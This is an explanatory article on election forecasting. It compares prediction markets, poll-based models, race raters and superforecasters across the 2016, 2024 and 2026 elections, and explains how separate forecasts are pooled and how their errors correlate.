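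Berg and colleagues found that a reader in June should trust the market over the headline poll. Erikson and Wlezien found that, in their data, the market added nothing to a careful reading of the polls. Both findings can be true. The evidence for each is weaker than the count of 964 polls suggests, because polls of the same election share errors and the study covers only five elections. The markets were also tiny. Crane and Strumpf put the combined trading in the main Iowa studies at under 0.01% of the volume on Kalshi's 2024 election contracts, so the old results may not apply well to today's exchanges.

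### What the 2024 studies found

Before the 2024 presidential election, critics dismissed the markets' higher odds on Donald Trump because the traders were young men, unrepresentative of the electorate. Crane and Strumpf confirm this description of the traders, finding that 86% of election traders on Kalshi were male and half were under 30.

A poll needs a representative sample because it asks people what they themselves will do, while a market needs only enough people with enough money who bet on what they expect instead of what they hope for. Crane and Strumpf find signs of both kinds of bettor. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and earned the lowest returns. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their home area voted. This supports the marginal-trader hypothesis, in which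 a small active group sets the price and the biases of everyone else matter little.

The accuracy of the prices varied by contest. The table compares Kalshi's average Brier scores with those of FiveThirtyEight's model on the same days. The last column shows what a trader would have earned by buying one contract a day on whichever side had a model probability above its market price.

| Contest | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's score | FiveThirtyEight's score | Return on each dollar from backing the model |
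|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | −92 cents |
| Presidency, all state contracts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | −8 cents |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | +5 cents |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | +58 cents |

The market's lead over the model was smaller where less money was traded, and in the House districts the model was clearly better. Crane and Strumpf argue that thin markets offer too little reward for anyone to do the research. Their data fit this, but the House contracts traded for only six days. The loss of 92 cents on the national race also calls for caution, because it counts a single outcome about thirty times. A trader who thought the race was a coin flip bought Harris contracts nearly every day, and they all expired worthless on one night.

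Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, also judged Polymarket better than the polls, particularly in the swing states. But they compared its prices with a simple average of each day's polls, which is open to the objection Erikson and Wlezien raised in 2008, and all seven swing states went the same way. Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, instead judged forecasts against the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. By that measure, poll-based models put Trump's chances too low and prediction markets tended to put them too high.

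The study of the 2024 campaign least favorable to betting markets, *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025), examined more than 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks before the election, with over $2 billion in trading. It counted a contract as accurate if its price gave the actual outcome a better than even chance. By this measure, 93% of PredictIt's contracts were accurate, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

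These three percentages don't measure the same thing, which weakens the conclusion *Price as Focal Point* (2026) draws from them, that the platforms with the most public authority are the least reliable. According to a later version of *Prediction Markets?*, the PredictIt figure is for the eve of the election, while the other two are averages over all active political markets. The exchanges also list different questions. Polymarket in particular offered many bets on oddities, such as whether a candidate would use a certain word in a speech, and these were the least accurate, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). Once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy.

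PredictIt still came out ahead after that adjustment, although it limited each trader to $850 per contract. Crane and Strumpf found the reverse for the presidential race, where PredictIt's score of 0.219 was worse than that of every market without tight limits on stakes. Their comparison is cleaner because it covers the same contest on the same days for every exchange, but it includes only one election. Clinton and Huang also found that more trading did not make prices more accurate for questions of the same type. It is still unclear whether more money makes forecasts better.

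Their evidence on efficiency is harder to explain away. A Harris contract and a Trump contract should have cost about $1 together, because one of them was practically certain to pay $1. If the pair cost 98 cents, anyone could buy both and make 2 cents. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices did not add up to $1. Fees and the cost of tying up money could explain small gaps, but the opportunities to profit were most common in the last two weeks, when traders would have had to wait only days for the payout. Prices for the same candidate also moved differently on different exchanges, and price moves in the national market often reversed. A one-day jump of a few points on one exchange is therefore as likely to be noise as a response to news.

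### Wisconsin and Brazil

David Crowley won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor on 11 August 2026 by less than half a percentage point. *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket had both given Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning. The polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong, so traders made the same mistake as the pollsters, with much more confidence. If the typical error on the lead is 10 points, a 95% chance requires a polling lead of about 16 points.

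Betting markets strongly favoured the loser of Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October, while late polls showed a close race. Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, had finished the first round on 4 October with about 47% against 45% for the sitting president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. *What Prediction Markets Say About Brazil's Runoff* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the next day Polymarket gave Bolsonaro about an 85% chance of winning and Kalshi 82%. Just before the runoff, both were still near 80%. A survey by the pollster Datafolha on 22 October had the two men level, and another, published the day before the vote, had Bolsonaro ahead by 50.5% to 49.5%. Lula won with 51.79% of valid votes, according to electoral court figures reported in EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula's Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026).

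A one-point lead with a typical error of 6 points gives about a 57% chance of winning. An 80% chance requires a 5-point lead, so traders must have assumed that the polls were understating Bolsonaro by about 4 points. They had some reason to, since Brazilian observers were used to seeing the Bolsonaro family do better than its polls. *Surprise win by Lula in Brazil* (Rybaltowski, 2026) notes that no candidate had come from second place to win since 1989. But that history covers only seven runoffs, and the first-round leader was at least 5 points ahead in all of them, while Bolsonaro's margin was about 2.

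Observers have offered several other explanations:

- The Chinese science blog 一个生物狗的科普小园 (2026), in *巴西大选翻车后，预测市场还靠谱吗？*, argues that prices often just restate polls with more confidence, and that new polls could not keep up with a campaign that changed within three weeks. This fits Wisconsin well. It fits Brazil badly, because the last polls there were close to the result and the traders departed from them.
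- Few people who knew Brazil could trade. The Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Levin, whose argument Zhang Yaqi, in *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发*, summarises, points out that Brazil's finance ministry had blocked Polymarket and Kalshi in April. Most of the money in the runoff period therefore came from abroad.
- The market was small. Levin also notes that Polymarket traded less than $32 million on the contest between the two rounds, against about $3.7 billion on the 2024 US presidential race.
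- A Polymarket trader known as FhantomBets blamed small bettors and maintained that professionals had put Lula's chance at 30% to 40%. If so, the professionals left a bargain on the table, since a contract worth 35 cents was on sale for about 20. They may have lacked the money or the nerve to close the gap, but the claim also came after the result.

Levin's explanations seem the strongest. They imply that the marginal-trader hypothesis fails when its conditions aren't met, since informed traders cannot correct a price if the law keeps them out. But these explanations don't account for Wisconsin, where Americans could trade freely.

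Defenders of the markets reply that some favourites have to lose. After Wisconsin, Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote that "5% is not 0%", and The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) makes the same case for Brazil. If prices are right, one in five favourites at 80% will lose, and those losses will get the news coverage. Wisconsin is stronger evidence against the traders than Brazil, because Crowley's win was ten times as likely under a coin-flip forecast as under a 95% price against it, while Lula's was 2.5 times as likely under Datafolha's tie as under the market's price.

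But the reply would excuse any single miss, so testing it requires a calibration check on many contracts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds that political prices are, on average, too close to 50%. An average dominated by ordinary contests can still hide a group of markets, such as foreign elections that locals cannot bet on, where prices are too far from 50%. Nobody has yet published enough results from that group to show whether this happens.

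Investors treated the Brazilian betting price as more reliable than it was. Levin estimates that shares gained about $130 billion in the weeks before the runoff and lost it when trading reopened. Betting markets were quicker once officials began counting. Mendoza (2026), in *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish*, recorded prices of 91% for Lula on election night, when the official count was 50.4% to 49.6%. This speed is useful for anyone following a count, but it does not show how well traders forecast a vote.

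### Can a few people move the price?

In the best-known case of a large trader, one person with several accounts built a position on Trump worth more than $30 million on Polymarket during the 2024 campaign, and many commentators suspected manipulation. Over the last month, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. That gap is roughly the most the trader could have moved Polymarket's price away from those on other exchanges, though traders elsewhere may have followed Polymarket. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024), a post on an economics blog, points out that the trader was pushing the price towards the eventual result and stood to make almost $50 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that the trader had commissioned private polls, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. If so, the price contained information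 from private polls that the public polls lacked.

One case can't show how easily a trader with no information could move a price, because nobody knows where the price would otherwise have gone. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on this question using 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly trade for status and for winnings they can give to charity. They randomly pushed each market's price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points, or left it alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

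Other traders reversed part of the change, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets whose currency converts to dollars gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that traders learn from the price itself. Someone who sees a price of 65% that would otherwise have been 60% may assume that other people know something, and raise their own estimate instead of betting against the price. Markets were harder to move when they had more traders or when another platform listed the same question, which gave traders another price to compare.

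Moving a market's price costs more when the market holds more money. Manifold, for example, sets prices with an automatic rule. A pool holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of "yes" is n/(n + y), and each purchase must leave y × n unchanged. If the pool starts with 100 of each, the price is 50%, and moving it to 55% costs about 11 units of currency. With 10,000 of each, the same move costs about 1,055.

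Earlier attempts to shift betting markets had mostly failed. Two researchers tried to move the Iowa presidential market in 2000 but could not make the change last, and a 1998 racetrack experiment found that large bets stopped affecting the odds within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi studied hundreds of markets, compared with two in the Iowa attempt, so they could detect smaller and longer-lasting effects. Their result covers only small price changes on a small platform. A sudden 30-point jump would look suspicious, and traders might reverse it sooner.

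Many real-money markets are just as thin. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 contracts on that year's US congressional races as of 10 August. On Polymarket, 87% of the contracts had less than $10,000 of trading, and $100 was enough to move the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of those still open to orders. Traders had by then bet $133 million on the midterms across three platforms, mostly on a few prominent races. A campaign could therefore raise its candidate's price in an obscure district for less than the cost of a newspaper advertisement, and the Manifold experiment suggests that some of the effect might last for weeks.

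The same briefing found that 1% of wallets, about 400, made 68% of Polymarket's congressional bets by value, and that ten wallets made 17%. The top 1%'s share was 83% in 2024. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be greater. Concentration doesn't make a price wrong, and on Kalshi in 2024 the traders with more than 5,000 trades, who made 79% of the volume, earned the best returns. But a price may reflect the bets of only a few dozen people, who read the same polls and can make the same mistake.

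Insider trading raises a different problem, because it can make a price more accurate. Zhang describes a case in which US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information about the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, to bet on Polymarket. In another, they charged an Alphabet engineer with using internal data to bet on Google's annual search rankings. Someone who knows that a raid is coming will buy until the price reflects it, which gives everyone watching the price accurate information.

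The gain comes at the expense of the other traders, who lose money to better-informed people they can't beat by reasoning well. If enough of these traders leave, the market gets thinner and cheaper to manipulate. Outsiders also can't tell an informed purchase from a manipulative one at the time, since both look like a sudden price rise without any news. And a price that reveals a secret operation may endanger the people carrying it out.

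Insiders have relatively little advantage when betting on elections. A campaign's private polls may be better than the public ones, but nobody knows the result before the count. With a raid, a treaty withdrawal or an emergency decree, a few officials know the decision before it becomes public. Market prices on such events may therefore reflect information that no poll could collect and that insiders usually have a legal duty to keep secret.

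## What do statistical models and expert judges add?

Statistical models use past polling errors to estimate how wrong current polls might be, and they can forecast the many races that nobody polls. Expert judges can make forecasts where there is too little history to fit a model, though most do so badly. In the 2026 midterms, the best models, the betting markets and a panel of selected forecasters had scores too close to rank.

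### Many predictors, few elections

A fundamentals model of presidential elections is usually a regression, a formula fitted to past results. A typical one looks like this:

vote share of the president's party = a + b × economic growth + c × approval rating + d × incumbent running

Growth and approval are this summer's figures, and the last term is 1 if the sitting president is a candidate and 0 if not. The forecaster chooses a, b, c and d so that the formula fits past results as closely as possible, then enters this year's numbers.

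Election models have few past results to draw on. Most use only elections since the Second World War, which left 19 presidential elections before 2024. Midterms are about as scarce, and *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2018) counts 2018 as the 19th modern one. But a forecaster can choose among dozens of predictors, such as income, inflation, unemployment, share prices, approval and years in office. Twenty predictors allow 1,140 sets of three. Even if none of the twenty had any real link to voting, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck. A forecaster who tries many formulas and keeps the best fit may end up with one that describes the past closely and forecasts poorly. Models with different but reasonable predictors can also give conflicting forecasts, as they did before the 2018 midterms.

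Events can also suddenly remove a predictor. According to *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, political scientists had estimated their models for an incumbent seeking a second term, and they had to submit their articles to a journal's forecasting issue by 17 July 2024. Joe Biden withdrew four days after that deadline.

Congressional elections provide more data because each one fills hundreds of seats. FiftyPlusOne uses five predictors for each seat: how it leaned in the last two presidential elections, incumbency, the candidates' experience in office, fundraising, and how far the incumbent has run ahead of the party in the past. Most of the predictive power comes from the presidential lean. The model lets each predictor's influence change from election to election. Incumbency, for example, now adds fewer votes than it used to, and a model that treated its effect as constant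 would understate the uncertainty in its forecasts.

FLIPR, the midterm model that FiveThirtyEight founder Nate Silver publishes on Silver Bulletin, handles the same problem by running two fundamentals forecasts. One uses only the seat's partisan lean and national polls, while the other adds incumbency, money, experience and scandals. Voters now stick so closely to their party that the simple version gets almost half the weight in many congressional races. Where the two versions disagree, FLIPR gives polls more weight and widens its uncertainty. They disagree in Vermont, for example, where a popular Republican governor keeps winning in a Democratic state.

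Each House election gives a forecaster hundreds of seats for estimating the effect of incumbency, but only one national swing. FLIPR estimates the national swing from House elections since 1946, using presidential approval, the previous House vote, polarization, and whether the election is a midterm. In early August 2026, this formula predicted that Democrats would win the popular vote by about 8.5 points. They won by closer to 14, but the final national polls, three months later, were no more accurate than the formula.

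### How a combined model works

FLIPR and the FiftyPlusOne model follow much the same steps. An invented Senate race a month before the vote shows what each step does.

The forecaster starts from a prior, an estimate made before looking at any polls of the race. Suppose the fundamentals put the Democrat 2 points behind, with a typical error of 8 points.

Next, both models average the polls, giving recent ones more weight and correcting for house effects, the tendency of a polling firm to land consistently to one side of its competitors. FiftyPlusOne measures a firm's average lean over all its polls of the cycle, then multiplies it by n/(n + 5), where n is the number of polls, because a lean measured from a few polls may be noise. If a firm's ten polls run 3 points more Democratic than the others, the model subtracts 2 points from each. This correction compares pollsters with one another,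 so it can't remove an error they all share.

Both models also shift polls of registered voters towards the likely electorate. Earlier versions of FLIPR included the assumption that this shift helps Republicans, which Silver dropped for 2026. They also correct polls that a party or campaign paid for. FiftyPlusOne finds that these polls overstate their side's support by about 2 points, while Silver Bulletin puts the bias at about 4. The two figures agree if the first measures a candidate's share and the second measures the lead.

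Most House districts never get a public poll. For these, FLIPR checks whether polls in politically, demographically and geographically similar places are running ahead of or behind what the national mood implies. FiftyPlusOne uses national polls, the district's past vote and the incumbent's record to predict what a poll would show.

In the invented race, the corrected polls put the Democrat 4 points ahead, with a typical error of 6 points. A simple way to blend the polls with the fundamentals is to weight each estimate by one over its squared error. This gives the polls 64% of the weight and the fundamentals 36%, for a blended lead of 1.8 points. If the two errors are independent, the blend's typical error is 4.8 points, smaller than either source's. By election day, FiftyPlusOne's House forecast is roughly half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% expert ratings. Four months earlier, fundamentals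 carry the most weight.

Opinion can still drift before the vote. *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, notes that polls moved by about 3 points in the last 70 days of the 1988 campaign and about 9 in 1976. In FiftyPlusOne's model, the uncertainty that comes from time grows with the square root of the days remaining, so it is twice as large 100 days out as 25 days out. Silver allows less drift than before because he found that the national picture now settles earlier. If drift adds a typical error of 3.6 points in the invented race, the total error rises from 4.8 to 6 points, and a 1.8-point lead gives the Democrat about a 62% chance of winning.

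Forecasting who controls a chamber also requires estimating how much of that error is shared between races. FiftyPlusOne divides the error into parts shared nationally and within each chamber, region, state and group of similar House districts, plus a part specific to each race. It estimates the size of each part by backtesting the model on every election since 2006, which produces about 100,000 past errors. Because those errors come from only about ten elections, the model gives extra weight to extreme misses. FLIPR has a similar structure, including errors tied to groups of voters. In one simulated election, for instance, Democrats might do better than expected among Hispanic voters and worse among Catholics.

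In the final step, each model simulates the election 40,000 times. In each run it draws one national error and applies it to every race, then draws the regional, state and local errors, adds them up and counts the seats. If Democrats win a majority in 31,600 runs, their chance is 79%.

Neither model uses betting prices. FiftyPlusOne excludes them because traders read the models, so a model that included prices would partly be using its own forecasts as input. Fortune (2026) quotes Silver's view that markets are not a good substitute for polls and do not belong in models.

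### Why the 2016 forecasts ranged from 72% to 99%

*Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that, on the morning of the election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. All three used largely the same public polls. Much of the gap came from how they treated errors that polls in different states might share.

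Donald Trump won in 2016 by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Chance's *Epic Fail?* lists FiveThirtyEight's polls-only odds for him in those states as 21.1%, 23.0% and 16.5%. If the three results were independent, his chance of winning all of them would be 0.8%, the product of the three. If one common error decided all three, it would be 16.5%, since any miss large enough to flip Wisconsin would also flip the others. The same state forecasts therefore imply very different chances of winning all three, depending on how closely forecast errors are linked across states.

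Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) shows how fragile a confident forecast can be. It imitates a cautious model and a confident one for a state like Michigan, where Clinton led by about 3.5 points. The table gives Clinton's chance under each model if every poll had overstated her lead by the same amount.

| Shared error against Clinton | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
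| None | 70% | 99% |
| 1 point | 65% | 95% |
| 2 points | 59% | 84% |
| 3 points | 53% | 63% |
| 4 points | 47% | 37% |

These figures match the normal-curve formula for turning a lead into a probability, with a typical error of 6.7 points in the cautious model and 1.5 in the confident one. Quanta's argument that both models would have forecast a Trump win if they had accounted for the actual 4-point error relies on hindsight, because nobody knew on election morning which way the polls would miss. A forecaster could only have allowed for a shared error of unknown direction. If that error were typically 4 points, the confident model's total error would have risen from 1.5 to 4.3 points, and its forecast would have been 79%.

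Natalie Jackson, who built the Huffington Post's model, later explained in an article for the Center for Politics how it came to give Clinton a 98% chance of winning. The model started at 84% in early October. Jackson had resisted adding sources of error that seemed subjective, so the main source of uncertainty was the time left before the vote. As the vote approached, Clinton's chance rose, even while some polls showed the race tightening. Jackson concluded that a forecaster who insists on a purely data-driven model will underestimate error.

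Sam Wang, co-founder of the Princeton Election Consortium, blamed the state polls, telling The New York Times that they had missed in a way not seen in earlier presidential years. This is a weak defence because, with so few elections on record, a forecaster should expect some errors larger than any yet seen. FiveThirtyEight had allowed for such errors using much the same polls.

Trump's victory was 14 times as likely under a 28% forecast as under a 2% forecast, and 28 times as likely as under a 1% forecast. That counts heavily against the extreme forecasts, but it doesn't show that 28% was right, since a 50% forecast would have scored even better.

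### Expert judges

Statistical models need past cases, so forecasters often have to rely on human judgement for events with few precedents, such as a treaty exit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known long-term test of such judgement, published in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

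On average, the experts did worse than someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and clearly worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly better on their own region than on others. Events that experts had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, which matters for anyone asking them about rare shocks. How experts reasoned mattered more than their credentials. Those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and revised their views, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big theory.

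For his next project, Tetlock worked with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In 2011 they entered a team of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, in a four-year forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of people gave probabilities in answer to questions about world events, and the organisers scored every answer. After each year, the organisers put the top 2% or so, known as superforecasters, in teams together.

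Choosing forecasters by their past scores can reward luck, as Aldous's simulated tournaments showed. But about 70% of superforecasters were still in the top 2% a year later, compared with the 2% expected from luck alone. They seem to have real skill, but their teams may also have helped, because superforecasters shared information with other strong forecasters while most volunteers did not.

Expert race raters at the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball place each US race on a scale from safe Democratic through toss-up to safe Republican. They talk to campaigns and see private polls. They are good at ordering races from safest to most vulnerable, but in midterms they have tended to underrate the party out of power.

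Morris (2026), in *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats*, checked Cook's House ratings 45 days before the 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022 midterms. The party out of power won 67% of the 131 toss-ups. It also won 95% of the seats rated as leaning its way, while the president's party won only 78% of those leaning toward it. In September 2026, taking the three raters' ratings literally gave Democrats about 218 House seats, the minimum for a majority. Correcting for the historical bias raised this to 228, but Democrats won at least 255. The correction was in the right direction but much too small. It is based on hundreds of seats but only four midterms, so its size is uncertain.

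Silver says the bias arises because raters tend to assume an even national contest until late in the campaign. In August 2026, their ratings implied a national Democratic lead of 2 points, while FLIPR estimated about 7. FLIPR therefore shifts all the ratings to match its own national estimate and keeps only the raters' ordering of the races. These adjusted ratings typically make up about a sixth of the forecast in congressional races with polls. In recent elections, including them has usually added only one or two correct calls out of roughly 500.

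### How the sources scored in the 2026 midterms

After the vote, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced that prediction-market favourites had won 479 of the first 487 races (98%). According to Boniello (2026), in *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*, Silver replied that traders had been smart to trust the polls and models, but that the better models had been more confident and reached their conclusions sooner. The 98% figure is not very informative, because most American seats are safe. In FiftyPlusOne's tests on past elections, the favourite won 96% of the time.

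Brier scores provide a better test, and three analyses report them. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compared forecasts of which party would control each chamber. *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (Blog @ Mark's Math, 2026) compared the two sources on individual House races the day before the election. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 Senate races. Morris built the FiftyPlusOne model and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so both were scoring their own forecasts.

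| What they scored | Brier scores (lower is better) | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the Senate | Silver Bulletin 0.032, FiftyPlusOne 0.043, Polymarket 0.056, Kalshi 0.060 | Morris |
| 415 House races | Polymarket 0.0249, FLIPR 0.0285 | Blog @ Mark’s Math |
| 16 Senate races | Superforecasters 0.086, Polymarket 0.101 | Good Judgment |

The rows are not comparable with one another. Hundreds of the House races were foregone conclusions, which pulls the average score down for everyone.

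Silver Bulletin gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the Senate, FiftyPlusOne 79%, Polymarket 76% and Kalshi 75.5%. Democrats won, so the more confident forecasts scored better, and a forecast of 100% would have beaten them all. Had Republicans kept the chamber, the ranking would have reversed, with Kalshi's Brier score the best at 0.57 and Silver Bulletin's the worst at 0.67. The result was only 1.09 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's forecast as under Kalshi's price, so this single event provides almost no evidence about which is more accurate.

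Morris adds that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of control of each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August. This supports Silver's claim that the models moved first. But the comparison uses the same two outcomes 95 times, and one national swing largely decided both.

The House comparison is the most independent of the three, and it favours the market. To test whether the gap of 0.0036 could be luck, Blog @ Mark's Math repeated the following step 100,000 times: it drew 415 races at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. The standard error was 0.0024, so Polymarket's lead is about 1.5 standard errors, which the post calls an advantage but not a decisive one.

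Even that is generous, because the method treats races as independent. The three largest differences between the two sources were all in North Carolina, so one misjudged state may account for much of the gap. The total gap over all 415 races is about 1.5 points of squared error. If FLIPR gives a Democrat 30% and Polymarket gives 60%, a Democratic win favours Polymarket by 0.33 and a loss favours FLIPR by 0.27, a swing of 0.6. Three such races ending differently would have put FLIPR ahead.

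Good Judgment published its scores before Alaska had finished counting, assuming that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, would win there. The Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), so the scores did not need to change.

The superforecasters' lead over Polymarket comes to about 0.24 points of squared error across the 16 races, all of it from Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina. In all five, the superforecasters rated the Democrat's chances higher than traders did, and the Democrat won. The clearest case was Iowa, where superforecasters gave the Democrat 52% and Polymarket 43%. The superforecasters may have judged each state better, or made one correct judgement about the national mood in a year when most Senate polls understated Democrats. We can't tell which from 16 races on one night.

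*It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* (Berry, 2024) disputes the pessimism of Grimmer and colleagues and argues that forecasts which have survived many elections are probably informative. The midterms are consistent with that. Both models and both markets had Democrats as clear favourites in both chambers, while The Economist's model had the Senate as a coin flip. It is much harder to tell which of several informative forecasts is best, and the 2026 scores don't show which is. The only defensible ranking is a coarse one that groups carefully built models, busy markets and superforecasters together, ahead of race ratings taken at face value.

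Because the forecasts were similar, they also missed some of the same races. In *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected*, Jeyaretnam (2026) compared ten pre-election forecasts and found that Democrats won more than a dozen House races that every forecaster had rated as toss-ups or as favouring the Republican. No average of those ten forecasts could have made the Democrat the favourite in any of those races.

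## How are separate forecasts turned into one?

Averaging polls does not remove the error they share, and neither does pooling polls with betting prices and expert judgement. The gain from combining sources therefore depends less on how many there are than on how often they miss in the same direction. The right formula for combining them also depends on how often they share errors. The usual formulas give combined probabilities ranging from 65% to 88% for the same three forecasts.

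### Why averaging works

In 1906 the English scientist Francis Galton visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox and studied 787 of the guesses. The average guess was very close to the true weight, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of it, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues recount in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research on pooling forecasts. The guesses that were too high cancelled out those that were too low.

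The gain is easy to calculate when the sources are equally good. Suppose n sources each estimate a candidate's lead with a typical error of s points, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of r × s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If three sources each have a typical error, s, of 6 points, their average has a typical error of 3.5 points when their errors are unrelated, 4.9 points when the correlation between errors, r, is 0.5, and 5.6 points when r is 0.8. At r = 0.8, adding more sources barely helps, because the typical error of the average cannot fall below s√r, here 5.4 points. In general, n sources are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so three sources with r = 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.15.

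Links between the sources matter most when the forecaster turns the average into a probability. If the average shows a 4-point lead, the normal-curve formula gives the leader an 88% chance with an error of 3.5 points, which assumes the sources are independent, and a 76% chance with an error of 5.6 points, which accounts for the links between them. In this example, treating three closely linked sources as independent makes the forecaster overconfident by about 11 percentage points.

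Sources that differ in quality should get different weights. The economists Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 which weights make the variance of the combined error as small as possible. For two sources with typical errors s₁ and s₂, the weight on the first is

w₁ = (s₂² − r s₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂),

and the other source gets the rest. For any number of sources, the weights are Σ⁻¹1/(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1), where Σ is the table of error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones.

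In the invented Senate race, the polls had a typical error of 6 points and the fundamentals 8. If their errors are independent, the polls get 64% of the weight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the polls get 77%, and at 0.75 they get all of it, because the fundamentals no longer improve the forecast. Above 0.75 the weight on the fundamentals turns negative, which means the formula subtracts part of the fundamentals forecast to cancel the error it shares with the polls.

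In practice nobody knows the correlation r. An estimate of 0.5 from ten past elections is accurate only to within about 0.25 either way, so the weights are uncertain too. If the true correlation is 0.5, the best weights give a typical error of 5.76 points. A forecaster who ignores the correlation and puts 64% on the polls gets 5.84, which is almost as good. A forecaster who estimates the correlation at 0.8 puts 110% on the polls and −10% on the fundamentals, and gets 6.25, which is worse than using the polls alone.

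Wang and colleagues report the same pattern across research on pooling, where weights that ignore correlations have usually done better than weights that try to use them, and plain averages have often beaten both. Econometricians call this the forecast combination puzzle, and most attribute it to error in estimating the weights. A forecaster can safely ignore correlation when choosing weights, but not when stating uncertainty. In the Senate example, ignoring it in the uncertainty estimate would mean reporting a typical error of 4.8 points instead of 5.8.

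### Pooling probabilities

Often a forecaster has only a probability from each source, without the underlying lead or error. Suppose that before a referendum a poll-based model puts the chance of Yes at 50%, the betting price implies 80%, and a panel of experts estimates 65%. The polls and prices before Brazil's 2026 runoff were broadly similar to those in this example.

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give 65%. The pool's Brier score always equals the average of the sources' scores minus the mean squared gap between the sources and the pool. The gaps here are 15, 0 and 15 points, so the pool's score is 0.015 lower than the sources' average. The pool scores 0.1225 if Yes wins and 0.4225 if Yes loses, compared with source averages of 0.1375 and 0.4375. In both cases, the pool does better than picking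 one of the three sources at random would on average, though the best source can still beat it.

The median is the middle forecast, also 65% here. It doesn't depend on how far away the others are. If the betting price rose to 97%, the linear pool would rise to 71% and the median would stay at 65%. Using the median protects a forecaster against a manipulated price, but it also discards the information in a price that rose because someone knew something.

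The log-odds pool averages the forecasts on the log-odds scale and then turns the result back into a probability:

ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃/(1 − p₃)).

The three forecasts become 0, 1.39 and 0.62. Their mean is 0.67, which corresponds to 66%.

The two averages nearly agree here because none of the forecasts is extreme, but they differ more for rare events. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecast of 0.1% and another of 50%, which the log-odds pool turns into about 3% and the linear pool into about 25%. If preparing for a shock costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, it is worth preparing when the chance of the shock is above 10%, so a government using the linear pool would prepare and one using the log-odds pool would not. A single forecast of exactly zero also makes the log-odds pool zero, so anyone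 using it on shocks should cap extreme forecasts first, at 1% and 99% for example.

An advantage of the log-odds pool is that updating on news before or after pooling gives the same forecast, as it should. Suppose a news report doubles the odds of Yes. The log-odds pool gives 79.6% in either order. The linear pool's forecasts differ slightly, at 78.1% if each source is updated before pooling and 78.8% if the pooled forecast is updated.

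### Adding evidence instead of averaging it

All of these rules produce a typical forecast. But if three people have each found different evidence for Yes, someone who knows all of it should be more confident than any of them.

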